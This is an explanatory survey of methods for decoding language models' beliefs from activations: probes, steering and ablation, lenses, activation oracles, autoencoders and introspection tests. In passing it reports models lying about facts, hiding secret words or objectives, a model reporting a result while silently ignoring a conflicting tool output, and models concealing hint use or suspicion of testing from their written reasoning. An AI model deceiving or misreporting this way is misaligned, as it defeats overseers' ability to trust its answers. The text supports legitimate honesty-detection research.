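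A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so a researcher who suspects that it lied about Australia's capital can enter "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in a fresh session, without the instructions that may have prompted the lie, and take the probe reading there. That reading comes closer to the model's standing belief than one taken during the lie. But it leaves out anything the model learned from the original conversation. If a user had supplied false information about Australia, the model might have sincerely judged at the time that the capital was Sydney.

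Several readings give better evidence than one. In the test with misleading examples, the probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA held up when the text before the question changed, which is some evidence that it was reading something that did not come from the prompt. If readings for "Canberra" also agreed across paraphrases, negations and questions that merely assume the answer, the weights would become an increasingly natural explanation. But nobody can try every input, and an untested wording could turn out like "basketeer".

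## When a readable signal counts as the model's belief

A probe that marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true in every wording has found a stable signal in the model's activations, but that signal may not be a belief. It might instead track what the training text presents as true, what most people think, or what the model is about to say. If it tracked majority opinion, a sincere but unpopular answer would look like a lie. A signal for the coming answer would agree with whatever the model said, so it would never reveal a lie.

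### Information, use and error

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a probe has found a model's representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is plural. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses how these conditions apply to belief. The same two philosophers showed that early truth probes failed on negation.

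The information condition requires the activations to carry information about the property. A probe's success on new sentences can show that they do. The use condition requires the model to use that information in the right way for its task. The misrepresentation condition requires that the activations could, in principle, represent the property incorrectly.

Grammar provides a clear example of a model using information that can be decoded from its activations. A model given "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner point out that decoding grammatical number from the activations shows only that the information is present. In an experiment they cite, researchers erased this information from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, so it must have been using the information.

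The misrepresentation condition distinguishes representations from other reliable signs by requiring that a representation can be wrong. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke from a machine at a concert isn't mistaken about anything. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is wrong about the tank, because its function is to show how much fuel is left. A belief must be able to be wrong in the same way, so a model that sincerely answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital must have a state that falsely represents Sydney as the capital.

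Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition that a state can be wrong redundant for belief, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one incorrectly. Although this means a model's state could be in error, a probe trained on correct labels might not detect the error. To test whether it does, researchers need cases where they know what the model has got wrong, which is one reason to deliberately train false beliefs into models.

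### Four standards

The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because the usual ways of getting honest opinions from people don't work on it. Economists can pay people for the accuracy of their stated probabilities, but a language model can't receive the money and may have no use for it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

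Accuracy means that the readings are mostly right about claims on which the model should have true beliefs. This standard matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. If a signal were often wrong and the model still performed well, something else would have to explain its performance. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where it makes sense to start with claims about whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy.

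To test accuracy, researchers can use settled facts on subjects that the probe did not see in training. If the readings are probabilities, the Brier score is a suitable measure. It penalises a reading of $x$ by $(1-x)^2$ if the claim is true and by $x^2$ if it is false. When a fraction $q$ of some group of claims is true, the average penalty for giving them all the reading $x$ is

$$q(1-x)^2 + (1-q)x^2 = (x-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

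The score is lowest when $x$ equals $q$, so exaggerated confidence makes it worse. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding claims that no model could have good grounds to accept or reject, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". A probe's reading for that claim should be about 0.5.

Like probe training, this test is limited to claims that researchers can label with confidence, which rules out "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". A model trained on misleading text might also hold false beliefs that were reasonable given that text. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness is a philosophically tenable standard, but they choose accuracy because it is much easier to test.

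Coherence means that the readings fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading, and a claim and its denial should get readings that add up to one. The method should also work on combinations of claims. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author". The laws of probability require

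$$P(A)+P(B)-1 \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\{P(A),\,P(B)\}$$

so the reading for the two claims joined by "and" should be between 0.7 and 0.8. Nobody has to know which claims are true to run this test. The readings for an even and an odd number of stars should add up to one, whatever the number is. But coherence alone is a weak standard, since a probe for what is true in some imaginary world could pass perfectly.

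Uniformity means that one decoding method works for every subject. A probe trained on statements about cities, for example, should also work on comparisons of numbers. If both subjects used the same direction but with the true and false ends swapped, Herrmann and Levinstein would count decoding them as two different methods. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement, because a readout is most useful on subjects where nobody already knows what the model believes. Uniformity also depends on the tools available. If the truth of complicated sentences is encoded in later layers, a method that predicted which layer to read could still be uniform.

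A model might track truth in different ways for different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single representation of them. Failing this standard is therefore better evidence that a model is hard to read than that it has no beliefs.

Use means that the model relies on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. In an imagined experiment by Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is better evidence of use than a changed reply to "Do umbrellas keep people dry?", because a belief ought to affect decisions that depend on it as well as answers to direct questions about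 it.

Testing whether a model uses a signal is harder for beliefs than for grammar. A researcher who changes a subject from plural to singular knows that the next verb should change from "are" to "is". A belief doesn't determine a single output, because what a model says also depends on its goal. An honest model and a deceptive one could both use the knowledge that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but the honest model would answer "Canberra" and the deceptive one might answer "Sydney". Herrmann and Levinstein therefore thought that comprehensive tests of use did not yet exist.

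All four standards apply to a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should persist or change during training or over a conversation. Meeting the standards is therefore better evidence of a judgement the model makes at that moment than of a standing belief.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers have two main ways to test whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and ablation removes a component from them. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and $x$ is an activation, then

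$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + c\,u, \qquad x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (u\cdot x)\,u$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the steering. Ablation removes everything along $u$, so a probe that uses only that direction would give every statement the same score.

A small example shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are both 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The model answers "true" when $0.1x_1 + x_2$ is positive. A probe that reads only $x_1$ is perfectly accurate.

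| Statement and intervention | Activation | $0.1x_1 + x_2$ | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no intervention | (1, 1) | 1.1 | True |
| False, no intervention | (−1, −1) | −1.1 | False |
| False, steered with $c = 12$ | (11, −1) | 0.1 | True |
| True, first number ablated | (0, 1) | 1 | True |
| False, first number ablated | (0, −1) | −1 | False |

Steering along the probe's direction makes the model accept a false statement because it pushes $x_1$ to 11, far outside its normal range. The model ordinarily hardly relies on that direction, since ablating it changes no answers and shrinks the gap between the two scores by only 9%. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can influence an answer, but the model may ordinarily get that answer from something else. Similarly, in the editing experiments, changing a layer could control a fact that the layer had not stored.

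Ablation is a more direct test, but it can mislead in both directions. If the model has a second route to the answer, as Hochman and colleagues found for most facts, removing the first may change little even though the model normally uses it. The probe may also have found only one of several truth signals, as the results of Bürger and colleagues suggest. But a model may also do worse after an ablation because the researchers damaged something unrelated, so they need to compare the result with the effect of removing a random direction.

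Good controls make steering more convincing. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims such as "The capital of France is New York", asked the corresponding question, and let the models reason before answering. They looked for a point in the reasoning where they could decode the answer the model did not go on to choose, but not the one it did. They then added the activation from that point at regular intervals as the model continued, rescaling the result to its original length each time. They used separate examples to find a steering strength that worked with little disturbance.

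For Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening the false answer had the intended effect in 85.4% of cases, and strengthening the true one in 66.7%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 75.5% and 83.3%. Adding noise or unrelated activations had no similar effect. But the researchers counted any shift in the two answers' relative scores in the intended direction as a success, so chance alone would give 50%. The vector they added was an entire activation, so it would also have contained whatever else the model was computing at that point, possibly including a plan to say "New York".

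Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also define belief in a way that makes use the main requirement. For them, a belief is a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. They compare the strength of two competing beliefs by how often they can decode each answer from the activations during the reasoning. A positive score favours the true answer and a negative one the false answer. These are Gemma's median scores on factual questions:

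| Prompt | Median score |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 |
| False claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 |
| False claim from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 |
| False claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 |

A belief should respond more to better sources, so the difference between Reddit and the encyclopaedia is what we would expect. The last row is harder to explain as belief, because an instruction to defer to the user gives the model a reason to say that New York is the capital of France but no evidence that it is. If the change in the score is a change in belief, then a model that follows the instruction believes what it says, and comparing its answer with its belief would show no conflict. The measure sometimes reveals an option that was strong during the reasoning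 but left no trace in the final output, so it isn't simply a copy of the answer. Even so, an intention to say something false can also guide a response, so a readout for checking honesty needs accuracy as well as use.

### The standards applied together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads.

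On accuracy, they found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth. On use, they found that steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour. This is good evidence that the directions can affect what models do, but as the two-number example shows, it doesn't establish how much the models rely on them without steering.

Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence across the models. They measured it partly by testing probes on datasets other than those used for training, and partly with calibrated probes. Among many claims that a calibrated probe scores at 0.8, about 80% should be true. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and nobody has set a level of coherence that would be enough. But moderate coherence is a practical problem for checking answers, because the verdict may depend on which wording of the claim the researcher tests.

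On uniformity, training probes on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This agrees with what Bürger and colleagues found when they trained on a balanced mixture of statements. It shows that a common direction exists, but not that the model treats truth about cities and truth about numbers as the same thing.

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, which is useful because researchers can switch off a head and see what changes, as Huan and colleagues did in their study of lying. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism. This is one of the less demanding views that count a state as a belief because of the role it plays. Someone who expects beliefs to be highly coherent could accept all of Mendozza and Søgaard's results and still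 reject their conclusion.

### Darwin and the aether

Role-play is a useful test of these standards because it makes a model assert things it would normally reject. When a model plays Charles Darwin in 1882, for example, it denies knowing about DNA. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) investigates whether a model in such a role also represents the character's mistakes as true.

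They studied ten historical figures and five typical people from particular periods. For each, they used Anthropic's model Claude to write 120 falsehoods that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They put Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B into character by several methods, from prompting to further training, and scored the statements with truth probes. On their scale, 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

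With only a prompt, Llama identified itself as the character in every test reply, but the probe scores barely changed. After the researchers trained Llama on 300 answers given in character, falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored 0.43, only 0.05 higher than before. Statements that were true both in the character's time and today scored 0.86. The falsehoods from that time must have started at about 0.38, so the probe rated plausible old errors well above ordinary falsehoods even without role-play.

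Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour. They made the model assert a falsehood in character, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After the same training, Llama stood by 14.2% of the falsehoods its character would have accepted, compared with 64.9% of statements true in both periods. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. In a separate test, when a later question depended on the period falsehoods, it reasoned from them 34.5% of the time.

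Two other kinds of training had deeper effects. In Open Character Training, researchers write a short account of a character's voice and outlook, train the model to prefer replies that fit the account, and then train the model further on its own reflections as the character. The other kind trains a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the model then behaves badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

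| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because they involve different kinds of falsehoods and different layers. The first two rows concern period falsehoods, while the probe score for emergent misalignment concerns falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities. The 0.124 score for Open Character Training comes from layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers read the misaligned model, the score for Open Character Training is 0.201.

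Emergent misalignment is a useful control because it substantially raised the model's probe scores for falsehoods. The method can therefore detect such a change, so insensitivity doesn't explain the tiny rise after ordinary role-play training. Scores also had a real but weak relationship with behaviour for individual claims. The models defended about 27% of claims whose probe scores were one standard deviation above the mean, and about 7% of those one standard deviation below it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of belief.

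### A scholar of 1500

The second experiment directly tested whether models use the signal. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ghosh (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. Truth probes' readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

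If the answers depended on the signal the probes found, removing it should have undone much of the role's effect. Ghosh removed the truth directions, and the effect shrank by 0% to 13%. For example, if a model accepted 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% as the scholar, even a 13% reduction in that 60-point effect would leave it accepting about 57%.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the role's effect. The role seems to change the reading and the answer separately, which would make them correlate even if neither caused the other.

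A probe can therefore be accurate even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads, at least for this effect. The experiment measured only what the role changed, so it doesn't show that models ignore these directions in all their answers. The results also cover only linear probes, and the models might use a truth signal that such probes can't isolate. Ghosh is fairly confident about the role's effect across the four families, but less certain about the mechanism.

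Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the readings shifted in the character's favour, but only slightly. When a model was prompted to play a character, the falsehoods that the character would have accepted always read as truer, relative to the matched falsehoods, than they did without the role. The two studies used different characters and statements, and mostly different models, so the shifts could well differ in size. Ghosh's result may even help explain theirs, because if the answers in role-play do not depend much on the truth direction, they can change a great deal while the reading along that direction changes only a little.

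But this also weakens one reason for thinking that a model playing Darwin keeps its modern beliefs, because a steady probe reading is less informative if the signal has little to do with the answers. The stronger evidence is that Llama readily gave up the period falsehoods when challenged.

### The model, the character or neither

Role-play doesn't fit the four cases of agreement and disagreement between an answer and a readout. Suppose a model playing a scholar says that the sun goes round the earth. If the probe marks this as false, the answer looks like a lie, and if the probe marks it as true, the answer looks like an honest error. Role-play is neither, and before classifying the answer we need to know whether the probe has read the model's belief or the character's.

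A belief may belong to the character a model plays and not to the model itself. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-32B on documents stating that "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false". The model then acted as though X were true when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. The model seems to have learned both that X is false and that a character called Qwen3 believes X, and the prompt determined which of the two it acted on.

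The ordinary assistant is also a persona in some sense, since post-training teaches the model how an assistant behaves. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a recent proposal that models constantly select the most suitable persona for the context. If that is right, starting a fresh session without instructions doesn't reveal the model's own opinion, because the answer still comes from whichever persona the model selects by default.

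Changing the character may also affect the readout itself. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, so probes developed on the usual assistant may work less well on other characters. The finding is about traits rather than truth. But if models also encode truth differently under different personas, the uniformity standard will have to cover characters as well as subjects, and a probe developed only on the assistant could give wrong results for the scholar of 1500.

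When Llama was only lightly trained to play Darwin, it may be that neither the model nor the character believed in the aether. Llama asserted the claim in character but seldom defended it and usually didn't reason from it, so the claim lacked much of what we expect of a belief, even a character's. After Open Character Training, there is a better case that the character held beliefs. Llama then defended most of its period falsehoods, used them in later reasoning, and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. It is less clear whether the model still had a different belief of its own, because the training also turned its truth direction a long way.

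Which belief matters for honesty depends on what the user has been led to expect. A user who asks the model to play Darwin isn't deceived when it repeats Darwin's mistakes, but one who asks the assistant whether X is true expects an answer based on the best information the model has, and the name "Qwen3" gives them no reason to expect otherwise. If the assistant falsely denies X, a reading taken only while the model is in that role could match the denial and make it look like an honest error. To find the discrepancy, a researcher would have to test the same claim under other names and roles and check whether the model treats X as true in those.

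## Decoding internal states into words

A truth probe scores only the statements it is given. A researcher who suspects that a model is wrong about Australia's capital can test "Sydney is the capital of Australia", but a false belief that nobody suspects will go untested. Methods that turn activations into words could uncover such beliefs, and they come closer to the running log of thoughts that Chalmers proposed. But a decoder that can write fluent sentences about activations has usually learned a lot about the world, and its own knowledge may end up in the readout.

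### Reading the residual stream before the last layer

The simplest decoder is the model's own final step, in which the matrix $W_U$ scores every token. The logit lens applies that step to the vector at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The tokens with the highest scores are the readout. Huan and colleagues used this method to find "Sydney" and "Melbourne" in the layers of a model that was about to lie.

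The logit lens works only if earlier layers represent a word in the same way as the last layer. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and in the last layer the first number favours "Canberra" and the second favours "Sydney". If a middle layer represents Canberra as (0, 1) and later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens will decode the middle layer as "Sydney" even though the model is about to answer "Canberra".

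In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a lens that corrects for this. It uses a Jacobian matrix, which records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activation at position $t$ would affect the final vector at that position and at every later position $t'$. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

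$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

In the two-number example, the matrix $J_\ell$ swaps the numbers, turning (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the lens outputs "Canberra". Because of the averaging, the lens picks out words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later, and not just the word it leads to in one context.

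An older method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's eventual output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show that output instead of the intermediate steps of a calculation. This would be a serious fault in a lie detector, because the readout would match whatever the model was about to say.

### The contents of the workspace

The researchers applied the Jacobian lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens picked up "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readout included "secretly" and "trick".

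To test whether the models used these representations, the researchers swapped one word's direction for another's and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself. This suggests that the model used "spider" to work out the number, and that the swap did not work merely because the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8".

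They also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. This is better evidence than steering alone that the model uses these directions, and it contrasts with Ghosh's finding that removing truth directions barely changed how a model answered in character.

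The researchers call what the lens reads a workspace, after a theory that the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for speech and reasoning. The workspace is also small in these models, accounting for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and the models use plenty of information that the lens does not pick up. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, yet no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. A model may therefore still have encoded "Canberra" even if the word is missing from the readout.

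Removing the workspace directions hardly affected factual recall on multiple-choice questions, but performance on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The lens therefore shows what is active and ready for use, and a standing belief will appear only if the text activates it in the right form. The basic lens also reads only single tokens, so it could miss a name split into several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a readout for longer expressions.

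A list of words also leaves out the attitude, which Chalmers's log must include. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept, it still appeared in the readout more often than when they didn't mention it. "Sydney" could likewise appear because the model is suppressing it.

### Putting an activation into another prompt

Whole sentences can express more than a list of words. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, gets them by running a language model a second time. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, describe the procedure:

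1. Run the target model on a text and record the activation at its last token.
2. Write a second prompt that asks about the activation, such as "The name of the city is".
3. Insert the recorded activation into the run on the second prompt and let the model continue.

Patchscopes requires no training if both runs use the same model. However, it often fails, and the usual scoring overstates how often it succeeds, because researchers insert the activation at every layer in turn and count a success if any of the resulting outputs contains the right answer.

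LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the decoder. In a typical training example, hidden instructions tell an assistant to talk like a pirate. The decoder gets activations from the conversation and must answer a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to about a million examples. Its decoders also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations.

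An activation oracle, as they call such a decoder, receives a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question. After the second layer, the software adds the recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula gives the added vector the same length as $h$, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence. A researcher can then ask any question, including ones unlike those in the training data.

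Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so it could not have known the secret words in advance. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

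In another test, they trained models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people. They gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food or sport. The oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly for openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained decoder scored about 5% on the open models.

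These facts were in the target model's weights but not in the prompt, so an oracle can recover some stored knowledge, though only a small part, once a name has activated it. Asking the openly available models directly worked much better, since they correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people. Their accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no, which suggests that the models had learned the facts in a fragile form. That may limit what any decoder could recover.

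### Whose knowledge is in the readout

An oracle trained from an ordinary language model will have learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Suppose the target model has encoded Sydney as the capital and sincerely gives that answer. If the oracle can tell from the activations only that the text is about Australia's capital, it may supply "Canberra" from its own weights, which would make the target's honest error look like a lie.

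In the first of several tests, Li and colleagues compared decoding from activations with answering from the original text alone. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA decoder built from Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, and so was the ordinary Llama model given only the text. Success on these questions therefore doesn't show that a decoder has learned anything from the target's internals.

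They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This was about as accurate as the LatentQA decoder on most of the tasks. A decoder may therefore be recovering the prompt from the activations and answering as anyone who read the prompt could, a confound researchers call text inversion.

The most informative test used invented people with invented attributes, so the researchers could control which model had learned the facts. The accuracies below are for LatentQA decoders across six attributes.

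| Who had learned the facts | Accuracy of a faithful decoder | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | Above zero | 0% |
| Target and decoder | Above zero | 15–33% |
| Decoder only | 0% | 12–45% |

The decoder in the last two rows had learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute, so some of its successes were probably lucky guesses. Even so, it did about as well whether or not the target had encoded the facts, so its answers are very weak evidence of what the target had encoded.

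Differences between the two tests may partly explain why the 0% in the first row seems to conflict with the results for activation oracles. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, people liked ordinary things such as pizza, and the oracle only had to match a familiar food to an unfamiliar name. The first-row test would have required it to produce words it had never seen. When Li and colleagues used ordinary attributes, shuffled so that nobody could guess them from a person's name, their LatentQA decoder scored between 0% and 8%. The oracles' more varied training may explain much of the remaining difference. A false belief about Australia's capital is more like the pizza case, because every decoder has learned the word "Sydney", although a decoder would also have a strong tendency to answer "Canberra".

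Later oracles are better, but they still invent answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that their replies were often too vague to be wrong, and confidently false when researchers pressed for details. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained new ones on questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, chosen so that the preceding text would not reveal the answer. They also found that some earlier tests had underrated the oracles. On one task, an oracle that nearly always replied "No" was 50% accurate, but its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.83.

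Bauer and colleagues recommend asking an oracle the same question several times. On secret words, its accuracy was 46.6% overall and 94.3% when at least eight of ten replies agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Agreement is useful here because the secrets are not encoded in the oracle's own weights. It would be much less useful for a question about Australia's capital, since an oracle could answer "Canberra" ten times out of ten from its own weights.

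### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a decoder without any questions or correct answers. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error:

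$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations of models including Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions stayed readable largely because the researchers had first trained the verbaliser to summarise texts.

One of their cases is close to the honesty check we are looking for. They asked Opus 4.6 to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect when the model gave the number, but not earlier, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traced the influence of internal features, supported the view that the model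 had worked out 491 before it used the tool.

A description can allow a good reconstruction without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training tests only whether a description identifies the activation. For example, a verbaliser could write "the model believes Sydney is the capital" whenever the activation encodes Canberra. If the reconstructor had learned to turn that sentence back into the Canberra activation, the reconstruction error would be zero.

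Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they could paraphrase the descriptions or translate them into French with little effect on the reconstruction, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. But if the descriptions consistently said "Sydney" where that was false, the error would survive translation too. They also found that deleting true claims about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy for checking individual claims. The descriptions often contained false details, but their general themes were more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the text by looking at it, but claims about what the model believes are harder to check.

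Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the best evidence that these descriptions do more than reproduce the input text, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. For nearly all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. Text inversion alone can't easily explain this, because Qwen did worse with the complete text. But training may have made the verbaliser better than the original Qwen at guessing these attributes.

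At the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims about the text, which reduced false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Neither their improvements nor longer training helped the descriptions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Determining this requires information about what the model would have done without the hint, which the activations may not contain.

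The decoder's own knowledge is also a problem here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an autoencoder to investigate a model with a hidden objective, but they built the decoder from a copy of that model, so its weights already contained the secret. This may be harmless if the aim is to discover what the model has learned, because the knowledge comes from the target's weights either way. But if the aim is to find out whether the model was relying on the secret at a particular moment, the decoder could report a belief that the model held but was not using. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead decoded the difference between each secret-keeping model's activations and those of the original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

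### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model to describe its own internal state is another way to decode that state into words. This requires no second model, and no outside decoder could match the model's knowledge more closely. But the description is another answer from the model whose answers are in doubt. A model that falsely says Sydney is Australia's capital can also falsely say that it believes this.

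A report can be accurate without introspection, since people can often work out what they must have been thinking from what they said, as an observer would. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its process is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models appeared to report on a setting that controls how random their output is, but failed this stricter test.

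Experiments that began in late 2025 put a known state into a model to test whether the model can report it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept to a running model and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes detected the added pattern and named the concept. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did so in only about 20% of trials, according to the news report *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*.

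A model can also pass this test without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from changes to the text they were reading. The models may have detected that something was odd without detecting whether it was in their activations or in the text. In a second kind of test, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations, and classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

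In *LLM Introspection*, a review published in December, Shiller (2026) repeated the concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The results are also complicated by models' tendency to deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AI. Shiller leaves open whether the most capable models are different, since outsiders cannot run these tests on them. Even if a model reliably detected injected concepts, it would be reporting a state that is active at the time. A model's standing belief about Canberra may be inactive until somebody asks about it, and the model's report is then the same answer that we wanted to check.

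### Written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer, so anyone can read it. The model also relies partly on this text to reach its answer. In the experiments that removed workspace directions, Sonnet 4.5's performance on math problems held up much better when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the written steps stored information the model would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

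What a model writes can leave out what decided its answer. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, describes earlier tests in which researchers put hints in multiple-choice questions. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar gap when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On seven of 16 sets of evaluations, the decoded activations suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, but the model never wrote it down.

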